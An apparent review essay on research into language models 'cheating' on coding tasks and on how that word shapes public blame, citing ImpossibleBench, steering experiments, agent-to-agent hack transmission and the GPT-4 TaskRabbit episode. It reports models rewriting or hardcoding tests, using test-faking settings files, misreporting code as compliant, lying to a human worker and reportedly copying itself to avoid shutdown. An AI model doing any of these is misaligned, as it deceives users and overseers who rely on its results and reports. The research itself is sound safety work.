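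I think the reply is right that such words can't be avoided, and the critique is right that a study has to justify using them. Before saying that a model "knew that it was cheating", a study should rule out a more mundane explanation, like Terrace's. One obvious alternative is that the model treats every file within reach as part of the task. Such a model would open the hidden answer in one game after another without mentioning it in its reasoning, and would say this was allowed if someone asked. That explains a good deal of what AISI and Roth and colleagues observed. But we wouldn't expect such a model to write that it shouldn't look at a file, or to leave the file alone because of the words "Don't cheat!". Those words almost completely stopped GPT-6 Astra from opening the file, while Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved much more as the mundane explanation predicts.

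## What changes a model's readiness to cheat?

A model that cheats out of habit and one that cheats on purpose can produce the same transcript, so rerunning a model with one condition changed is more informative than reading a transcript. Adding the reminder "Don't cheat!" was informative in this way for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers have changed the wording of a task, a model's internal activity, and what developers tell a model during training.

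### Tests that contradict the specification

Such experiments need a reliable measure of cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from programming tasks in two established collections, using a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In some tasks, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In others, two tests require different results for the same input. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

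The researchers chose instructions meant to keep cheating low. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76 percent of the realistic software tasks with one altered test and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9 percent of short, self-contained puzzles with one altered test.

For the puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The next left out the request to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time under both, so that request was not the main cause. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. It cut GPT-5's rate to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent.

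The loosest instructions give an agent two orders that it can't both obey, so choosing the tests over the specification isn't obviously cheating. That conflict doesn't excuse o3's 33 percent rate under the strictest instructions, because those instructions covered exactly this situation.

Zhong and colleagues also tried locking the test file. Agents could read it, but the scoring undid any edits. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. It did not stop other methods, such as recognising a specific test and returning the expected answer. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including creating an object that counts as equal to any text it is compared with.

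If looking for another way to cheat when one is blocked is a sign that a model is aiming to pass the tests, Opus 4.1's cheating seems more habitual than GPT-5's. This evidence is suggestive at best, because locking the tests also signals that they are off limits, and Opus 4.1 may have responded to that.

In another variation, agents could end the session by asking for human help. On the realistic tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. The instructions had already told all three models to stop and explain, but without the option to ask for help, each failed submission led to another rejection and another turn. A model trying to pass by any means would have kept cheating instead of asking for help, so most of GPT-5's cheating seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give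 up.

### A test borrowed from criminology

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "innovation" for turning to illegitimate means to reach a goal when legitimate ones won't work. Robert Agnew added that strain, such as repeated failure and criticism, makes this more likely. Ozer and Nti (2026) tested both ideas on language models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, without claiming that the models feel strain.

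The researchers wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification, said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file. Some runs added a history of failure and criticism or a threat of shutdown. Half included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. They registered their predictions before running five models through 600 attempts.

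Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the faulty test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Pressure seemed to increase cheating and the auditor note seemed to reduce it, but neither effect was statistically significant after the planned correction for testing several hypotheses at once.

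The effects look clearer when considered separately, though the researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the data. Among the three models that cheated, a history of failure raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 percent, while the shutdown threat left it almost unchanged at 67 percent. The auditor note lowered GPT-5.6's rate from 97 to 75 percent. In a later extension, it lowered Kimi K3's from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 of 60. DeepSeek and Qwen wrote much more about being caught when the note was present, but cheated about as often.

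A short addition to the instructions had a far larger effect. It told the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, that it should leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. No cheating was recorded in 280 attempts by seven models. Under the original instructions, the five models that cheated did so in 88 percent of comparable attempts.

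Ozer and Nti conclude that the models were always able to resolve the conflict honestly, and differed in how they resolved it when nobody had said which instruction came first. This weakens the case for calling the original behaviour cheating. GPT-5.6 never touched the test file, so it obeyed the one explicit ban, and the instructions made passing the condition for acceptance. The addition also did more than settle which instruction came first, because it made an honest failure acceptable. The exit worked in *ImpossibleBench*, which suggests that making honest failure acceptable matters too.

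Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, examined all 467 cheating attempts, including GPT-5.6's own and those by two models added later. They agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97 percent of attempts, and had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34 percent. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly to the user in 70 of its 83 cheating attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its attempts and never explained the conflict clearly. In 64 of them, it presented the code in its report as following the specification. An honest choice between unclear instructions explains Kimi's conduct well, but it doesn't explain why Gemini misled the user.

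Asking models in advance would not have revealed any of this. In a separate study of workplace dilemmas, GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut all 200 times, usually on moral grounds.

Ozer and Nti also gave models a questionnaire that measures how steeply people discount a later reward. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, but 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier set of answers. A model given the same questions twice may treat the repetition as a request to answer differently. An experimenter who adds "you have failed repeatedly" to a prompt therefore can't easily tell whether the model is responding to failure or to an apparent request for a different answer.

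### Desperation inside the model

Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the prompt alone and steering the model, which means adding a pattern to its internal activity or subtracting one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. To find the pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that accounted for much of the variation in neutral text.

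The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, even though nothing else in the message changed.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes programming tasks with impossible requirements. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than an ordinary solution could. The pattern for "desperate" was weak at the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked as the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a fast function that worked only for lists with that property. The pattern subsided once the tests passed.

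This sequence might accompany the cheating without causing it, so the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Adding "calm" reduced cheating. Subtracting it increased cheating, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone reading only that text would have had no sign of what was influencing the model.

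Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, but stress that the states don't imply that the model feels anything. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing, including a fictional character's, and the researchers found no lasting mood.

### Subtracting "this is going badly"

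An emotion such as desperation is only loosely tied to how a task is going. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the model's activations that was closer to its assessment of its own progress. They chose 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a damaged backup, and had each model write short passages about them. In some passages every attempt worked roughly as expected, and in others fixes failed or broke something else. They told the models not to name emotions or say how the task was going, and no passage involved cheating. They got the pattern by subtracting the average activations for the "going well" passages from those for the "going badly" ones and applying a clean-up like Anthropic's.

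To check this, the researchers gave the models a sentence saying that a fix had failed a certain number of times and that the test run had taken a certain number of seconds. The pattern grew stronger with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

They then followed the open model Qwen3.6-27B through an impossible task from *ImpossibleBench*. In runs that ended in cheating, the pattern grew from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the total size of the model's activations over the ten turns before the model first changed a test. Over a matching period in the other runs, it grew by only 0.2 percentage points. After the cheating, it fell almost to the level of runs on a solvable version of the task. But no particular level triggered cheating, since nearly three-quarters of the runs without cheating reached the level at which others cheated.

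Without steering, Qwen cheated in 97 percent of runs on one such task. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the pattern at a strength equal to a quarter of the size of the activations, the rate fell to 39 percent. On another task, adding the pattern at the same strength raised the rate from 41 to 87 percent.

On the first task, subtracting other patterns at the same strength had less effect. Subtracting desperation lowered the rate to 64 percent, and a pattern for impossible tasks lowered it to 80 percent. A random pattern had no effect, but nostalgia, chosen because it is unrelated to the task, lowered the rate to 83 percent. Part of any such reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of the pattern.

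Adding or subtracting the pattern at a strength of 0.25 changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes, but it still recognised that nothing could satisfy the tests. With the pattern subtracted, the runs without cheating kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the limit, and the runs that still cheated did so later, typically at turn 62 instead of turn 45. With the pattern added, the model noticed the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner. The lower cheating rate with the pattern subtracted was therefore not due to the model missing the problem, though ideally it would have reported the contradiction and stopped.

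Subtracting more of the pattern eliminated cheating, but this result is misleading. The table covers the first task. Its last column shows, for runs without cheating, the share of replies that mentioned the contradictory tests after a rejection.

| Strength subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies that mentioned the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

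In 13 of 20 runs at the greatest strength, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message saying it had failed. It stopped cheating because it no longer registered the failure that had led it to cheat. The usual check, running the model on a solvable version of the task, did not reveal this. The model solved that version in all 20 runs, since treating the test as passed does no harm when the solution is correct.

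The results were less clear in the two other models. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the pattern lowered cheating on an *ImpossibleBench* task from 42 to 20 percent, and adding it raised cheating to 56 percent. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. The researchers gave that model solvable programming problems and an off-limits function that returned the answers. Subtracting the pattern cut the use of this function from 18.7 to 4.0 percent of runs. But one of two random patterns cut it to less than 1 percent, apparently by making the model reason much longer and so solve more problems honestly. By the standard the researchers had set in advance, the effect was not specific to "going badly".

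Steering also made no significant difference to Gemma on a CheatBench task, where no instruction forbids copying the competitor's work. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the pattern drives only intentional cheating, when a model does something it knows is forbidden. A simpler explanation is also possible. Most of the runs that cheated opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, so Gemma had little failure to respond to. With only 100 runs in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

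These results count against the simplest kind of habit, in which the model edits a test whenever one stands in its way. With the same file and the same view of the tests, the model cheated far more or less often depending on how badly its activations represented the task as going. A more complicated habit, of editing tests after enough failure, would explain the results just as well. The interventions were also about ten times as strong as the pattern's natural rise before cheating, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues accept that the pattern probably accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs without intervention.

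### Hacks that pass between agents

Agents often work with code other agents wrote. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) asked whether a hack learned by one agent would appear in the work of others. They first trained small models on documents about a testing program with known weaknesses, then rewarded the models for passing its tests. One model learned to add a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes, and another learned to end the program early with a signal that reported success.

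The researchers then showed some of this code to agents without the training, presenting it as reference material from a teammate. The code came from other tasks and had all passed the flawed tests. The researchers counted a new submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter set.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 51.5 percent of its own submissions after seeing three from the agent that used settings files, and in 84.9 percent after seeing ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 69.1 and 76.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's stayed below 1 percent. The early exit spread much less. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because a settings file looks like ordinary testing equipment, whereas a bare command to quit has no apparent connection with the task.

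GPT-5.5 became more likely to hack after its first submission failed. Once it had received the error messages, it produced a hack in 14.5 percent of cases with three references and 24.9 percent with ten. Hacks also spread through plans written in plain language, although the agents that wrote the plans had trained only as programmers.

Whether a hack persists after the original agent leaves depends on a simple ratio. Suppose that a small fraction *x* of the passing submissions in circulation are hacks and that each new agent sees *k* submissions. The chance that one of them is a hack is about *kx*. Let θ be the probability that an agent produces a hack after seeing one, and *u* the probability that it solves the task honestly when it sees none. The next round will contain about *kx*θ hacks for every *u* honest passes, so the fraction of hacks is multiplied by:

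R = *k*θ / *u*

Hacks become more common if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For example, with five references and a one-in-ten chance of copying, R rises from 0.63 to 1.25 when the share of tasks that agents solve honestly falls from 80 to 40 percent. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks across the full set of tasks, but hacks persisted in several chains of agents on hard tasks. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the hacks multiplied, and the comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive.

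The biological sense of cheating can apply to finished models when agents copy each other, because a hack that passes then leads to more hacks with no further training. It had seemed hard to extend to finished models because a doctored test doesn't normally make doctoring more common. The agents that copied a hack may not have thought they were cheating, since a teammate's passing submission looks like evidence that the method is acceptable. This reasoning appears in some of the comments.

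### Permission during training

Hu and colleagues also examined the effect of forbidding hacks while rewarding them. They described the tricks to four small models under five framings, ranging from a request to use them to a ban. All four models learned to hack. A ban delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. When the instructions opposed hacking, the models' reasoning often hid or disguised what the code did. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

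In an earlier study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learns to hack during training can go on to misbehave more broadly. They also found that telling the model during training that hacks are acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, changes what else it learns from being rewarded for them. This is surprising if one thinks that training only strengthens the rewarded actions.

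One explanation is that the model represents an unauthorised hack as wrong, so rewarding the hack makes the model more willing to do other things it represents as wrong, even in unrelated tasks. If the developers have allowed the hack, it isn't a violation, and rewarding it doesn't have this effect. Similarly, a child whose parents praise a successful lie may learn that lying works, but praise for bluffing at cards teaches the child only to play cards.

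The other explanation doesn't require the model to understand that cheating is wrong. In human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things as well. Training a model to do what human writing calls cheating may make it more likely to play that kind of character, including the character's other bad behaviour. If the model has permission to take the shortcut, the character becomes someone following instructions, which is associated with different behaviour. Ozer and Nti favour this explanation of their own results. In their workplace dilemmas, answers that took the shortcut contained an average of 3.23 of the excuses that criminologists have catalogued among offenders, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. They think the models probably learned these excuses from human text, along with the behaviour.

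Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that permission breaks a link between repeated failure and hacking that training would otherwise strengthen. Their steering results show that the associations can't all depend on the word "cheating". They took a pattern from stories about pianos and backups, with no cheating in them, and steering Qwen with it changed how often the model cheated. Qwen may still have learned the connection from human writing, in which people whose work is going badly often cut corners.

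The addition that stopped cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment is better evidence that models respond to the content of a rule. It specified only which instruction took priority and what to do about a conflict, without labelling anything a hack, a cheat or wrong. A model that reacted only to words of disapproval would have had little to react to. But a model can follow a clear rule without representing a breach of it as wrong.

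The two explanations of how permission works lead to different predictions when the permission is invalid. Suppose that during training a model reads the same message that hacks are acceptable, sent in some runs by the developer and in others by a stranger with no authority over the task. If permission works by removing disapproving associations, it should work about equally well from either source, unless the model has also learned associations with authority. If the model represents the hack as a violation of what the developer wants, the stranger's permission should make much less difference. Researchers could make the test harder to pass through association alone if they invented a kind of hack and gave it a neutral name, so that the model had to work out from the instructions whose permission counted.

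## How does the word "cheating" change what people believe and whom they blame?

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a box, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, often as characters in a fight or a chase, though nobody had suggested that the shapes wanted anything. Readers may see motives in an AI system's behaviour just as readily, even before a reporter calls it cheating. To find out what the word itself adds, researchers have to describe the same behaviour in different ways.

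The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), thinks people credit chatbots with an instinct for self-preservation because chatbots use language so well. She points out that nobody worries that a video generator will resist being switched off. But people also saw minds in Heider and Simmel's shapes, which used no language, so language can't be the only cause, though it probably helps.

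### Describing a system as an agent or as a tool

In October 2018 Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected, printed and marketed the picture. Other people had invented the algorithm, and a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat, had written code that Obvious apparently reused with small changes. Obvious still told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art", and kept all the money.

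Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, asked whether such language affects who gets the credit. In their first study, people read about an AI artwork that either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system and of four human parties: the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who picked the final work, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work supplied the training material. They also answered four questions about how human-like the system seemed.

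People who rated the system above the median for human-likeness gave it an average responsibility score of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. The correlation between human-likeness and responsibility was 0.50 when the artwork drew a fine, and 0.21 and not statistically significant when it sold well. The printed statistics imply about 127 participants. But people who saw the system as more human-like also gave more responsibility to the technologist and the crowd. Some of them may have given high ratings to everything, which a correlation can't rule out.

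The second study dealt with this by assigning about 320 people at random to one of two descriptions. One presented the AI as a tool that a human artist used, and the other presented it as an artist in its own right. For two groups of equal size, we can convert the published *t* statistics into effect sizes with the formula

*d* = 2*t* / √*n*

where *n* is the total number of people and *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The "agent" description raised the AI's responsibility by about 0.29 standard deviations and the technologist's by 0.35, and lowered the artist's by 0.38. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, the artist's share fell by 0.60 and the technologist's rose by 0.49.

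An effect of 0.29 is modest. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the "agent" description would give the AI more responsibility about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the description made no difference. The evidence for this effect is also weaker than the published p-value of 0.0004 would indicate, because the *t* statistic of 2.59 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 on a one-sided test.

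Some critics expect human-like language to reduce the responsibility of everyone involved, because the machine takes the blame. Epstein and colleagues mention an experiment by Gill that fits this worry. Participants thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, and the responsibility they placed on the car accounted for the difference. In the art experiment, however, responsibility moved from the artist to both the technologist and the machine. The pattern was the same for fines and awards. People in both groups still held the artist most accountable, then the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

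If this carried over to the coding agent that rewrote a test, calling the agent a cheat might shift some blame from the person who set the task to the company that built the model. The parallel is rough, because the artist in the experiment had both trained and used the system. The two descriptions also differed by much more than one word, yet changed how human-like the system seemed by only about 0.31 standard deviations. People evidently also relied on their own views of AI.

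### Blaming a robot that knew

In ordinary use, "cheated" implies that someone knew about a rule, so it matters whether people believe machines can know things and blame them accordingly. For *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed their checks. Each person read a story in which someone named Jarvis used a fertiliser on a farming company's potato fields, and the fertiliser polluted the groundwater.

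Depending on the story, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. In half the stories, a dry season left the pollution undiluted and many people fell ill, while in the rest heavy rain prevented any harm. Each of the twelve versions had about 43 readers.

Readers' ratings of blame and wrongness depended far more on whether Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a person or a machine. Stuart and Kneer report effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. For blame, the figure was 0.219 for whether Jarvis knew, 0.038 for what kind of agent Jarvis was, and 0.002 for whether anyone fell ill. For how wrong the act was, the figures were 0.189,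 0.001 and 0.018, in the same order.

People seem to mean it literally when they say a robot "knows" something. The researchers showed participants four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people had meant the word loosely, they should have preferred the quotation marks or the talk of information when Jarvis was a robot, but they showed no such preference. This is a concern for evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which calls behaviour cheating without necessarily implying deceptive intent, because readers who miss that qualification may well take the word literally.

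But the experiment doesn't show that people would conclude on their own that a robot knew something. Participants read that "Jarvis knows this" and were then asked whether Jarvis knew. The story also referred to the robot as "who" and "his", and said that it made its own decisions. A version about a spraying system whose database listed the side effects would have described much the same machine without implying that it had a mind. Stuart and Kneer raise the related worry that participants may have imagined futuristic robots, and propose repeating the study with more detail about what the AI can do.

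The result suggests that if a reporter writes in a headline that a model knew it was breaking a rule, readers will probably accept the claim and judge the model more harshly, whereas a researcher would first want to know how anyone had established it. Jarvis's knowledge of the pollution also made participants more inclined to think that it *wanted* to pollute (0.132), although average agreement stayed below the midpoint. So telling readers that a model knew what it was doing can also make them more inclined to believe it wanted to do it, even if nobody has claimed that.

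When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than when the rain had prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer think readers may look for a responsible human once real harm has occurred. However, they asked only about Jarvis, so they can't tell whether the blame moved to anyone else. The difference in blame between the two outcomes was barely significant when the robot knew (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't. The findings also conflict with earlier work by Malle and colleagues, who found that people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions.

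Lying is closer to cheating than careless farming is. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Kneer tested whether people think a robot intends to deceive when it says something it has represented as false. People attributed that intention to the robot about as readily as to a human, called its statement a lie, and blamed it about as much.

### Trust and competence

Words also affect how capable or trustworthy a system seems, though less consistently. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Langer and colleagues (2022) called decision-making software an "algorithm", a "computer program", "artificial intelligence" and so on. The term changed how complex people thought the software was and, for some uses, how much they trusted it. In driving-simulator experiments by Waytz and colleagues, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a human name and voice.

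In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, written with or without human-like terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. Trust depended more on the combination of product type and kind of human-like wording than on human-like wording by itself.

None of this directly shows how the word "cheated" affects trust, because it might have two opposing effects. A system that cheats sounds dishonest but also clever enough to get around its examiners, so a reader might trust its reports less and overestimate its abilities. A single question about trust could average out the two effects and make it seem that the word had no effect.

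### From a test transcript to television

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. In one run, GPT-4 told a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit that it was a person with poor eyesight. ARC's *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces most of the transcript.

The opening prompt told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software, and instructed it to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model wrote the advertisement and offered $20. It had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed as it directed and described each resulting page in text.

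The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have failed for the same reason. The researcher replaced this reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a picture of the puzzle, and he solved it.

The worker didn't ask whether he was dealing with a robot until the website showed another CAPTCHA, and he added a laughing emoji to the question. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should "make up an excuse", then sent the line about its eyesight. He solved the second puzzle too. The model gave him five stars and a 10 percent tip before entering his answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher didn't want to trouble him further and ended the run.

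The model generated the lie without anyone suggesting it, although the false name had already given it a human identity to maintain. The plan to hire someone came from ARC, which at the time allowed human help with seemingly trivial obstacles because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of current models.

In March 2023, OpenAI published a version of the story in the system card that accompanies its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A system card describes a model's risks and how it was tested. The story begins with the model messaging a worker to get a CAPTCHA solved and ends with the worker providing the results. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI warned that it had "cherry picked" its examples and reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. The table lists the facts that people kept when they retold the story.

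| Version | ARC told the model to hire a person | A researcher operated the browser | A researcher supplied a hint | The last CAPTCHA expired | GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card, March 2023 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Press report, the same week | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Television interview, autumn 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |
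| Critical essay, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The press report is Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*. Its writer admitted that some details were unclear but still wrote that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived" someone to get "what it wanted done". Futurism's *No, I’m not a robot* called the model "seriously crafty" and presented the episode as an algorithm escaping human control. It also said the request for help "actually worked", though it worked only up to the point where the CAPTCHA expired. A writer for The Spectator Australia added a motive by claiming the chatbot had lied "to protect itself". Nothing in the transcript supports that motive, since the worker's question threatened the task, not the model.

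ARC quickly gave more information in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), dated 17 March, the week of GPT-4's release, and the transcript followed. Yet in autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on the American talk show *Morning Joe* as if the plan had been the model's own. In his telling, GPT-4 failed a CAPTCHA test, went to a website for hiring people, and duped a worker into helping. He concluded that AI can already "manipulate people". A host called the example terrifying. According to Quanta Magazine, the audience gasped when Harari told the story on *The Daily Show*, and he repeated it in the *New York Times*.

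OpenAI's summary in the system card was plainly worded, but it left out nearly everything about the human role. Loaded words such as "tricked" came later. Even without them, someone who had read only the system card would naturally have supposed that hiring a worker was the model's idea. One more sentence about the prompt would have corrected that impression in a way that neutral language could not.

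Quanta Magazine's essay restored most of the missing facts but introduced new mistakes. It names ARC as the organisation that ran the experiment, but then says OpenAI's researchers told the model to use TaskRabbit. It explains the hint by saying the AI forgot what it was doing, when the model had proposed a different, unworkable plan. The editors corrected the essay's description of the human guidance four days after publication.

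The essay also discusses a similar claim by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server and "really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay compares this claim with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In those transcripts, the chatbot had been told to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so his account was also based on a developer's summary.

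The argument over how to word the CAPTCHA story has continued despite more careful versions. Some researchers cite it as a case of a model lying "spontaneously", arguing that nobody told GPT-4 to lie. Their critics answer that this description makes the model sound more competent than it was. GPT-4 did produce the lie unprompted, but it was told to hire the worker, so each side is right about part of the run. Dharna and colleagues explain the heavy human scaffolding in their retelling, but they put it under a heading in which GPT-4 "recruits humans". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a one-sentence description in which GPT-4 poses as a visually impaired person. The entry's standard fields, however, list OpenAI as the developer and OpenAI and the researchers as deployers, so even a very short record can identify the people involved.

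### Testing the word itself

None of these experiments compares "cheated" with a neutral description of the same reward hack. Such a comparison would probably need to keep the facts the same and change only the wording, because people telling the CAPTCHA story changed the words and left out facts at the same time.

In one possible experiment, every participant reads that a user forbade a coding agent to edit the tests, and that the agent changed the expected answer in a test file and reported success. Half also read that the agent "cheated". The researchers then ask whether the agent knew about the ban, whether it meant to mislead the user, and how much blame the user, the developer and the agent deserve. Both groups need the full account of the edit, because otherwise only one group would learn, from "cheated", that the agent had broken a rule, and any difference in their answers could come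 from that information rather than from the word. Two more groups could read the same two versions without being told about the ban, to compare the effect of a loaded word with the effect of a missing fact.

This would take many people. Each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5 percent threshold. If "cheated" had as large an effect as the whole "agent" description had on how much responsibility people assigned to the AI in the art experiment, roughly 0.3, each group would need about 180 people. A single word may well have a smaller effect, and an effect half as large would require about 710 per group.

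Even a clear result would apply most directly to people like those who took part. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a description caused a difference in the sample, but it doesn't make the sample typical of a country. Paid volunteers also read one short story and then answer questions about blame, whereas a newspaper reader may never ask who is to blame, may have read three other articles about the incident, and may forget the wording by the next day. Researchers who measure opinions only straight after people read the story can't tell whether the effect lasts.

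Researchers sometimes overlook these limits. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship and generative AI, cites the art experiment as evidence that "the public automatically transfers" some credit and responsibility from the artist to the developer. An average shift of about a third of a standard deviation among 320 people doesn't support "automatically", since many participants presumably didn't shift at all. The paper adds that the transfer happens even when the artist makes the final selection, but in Epstein and colleagues' experiment a separate curator made it. Epstein and colleagues encourage some of this overstatement by presenting their question as how "the public" assigns credit.

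*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment on 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. It used representative samples, which give better grounds for claims about a population. The experiment varied the tool a person used, not the language describing it. Participants generally gave people more credit for a good result when they had used a language model personalised on their own earlier writing than when they had used a standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful results, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more when they had used any language model than when they had used none. If national samples differ over whether a person used AI at all, a finding about "cheated" from American volunteers shouldn't be assumed to hold in other countries.

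## Should such words be used of machines at all?

In late August 2026, days after OpenAI and the METR and Redwood Research investigators reported on the Hugging Face break-in, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in an essay, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He wanted to explain the two reports, which ran to nearly 130 pages, in plain English. He described three successive "civilizations" of agents, compared two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and wrote of agents that grew giddy with excitement or died trying. The essay went viral, and an angry dispute followed over whether anyone should describe software this way.

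### The argument over "civilizations"

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay dangerously misleading. The blogger David Roberts records several of his objections. Patel had written that, to the AI, the work probably felt like a week of banging its head against a wall. Seth answered that the agents are lines of code and don't experience time or anything else. He wrote that they do not feel, think, want or figure things out, and that they can't die because they were never alive. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes him comparing the agents, which follow their code, to water that "finds its way down a slope".

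Seth's objection is strong against "felt" and "giddy". He holds in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to belong to life than to computation. Even someone who disagrees would need some evidence of excitement before reporting it, and an agent's excited wording is very weak evidence. The objection is much weaker against "figure things out", because the Sokoban network compares routes and drops the ones that don't work, whether or not it feels anything.

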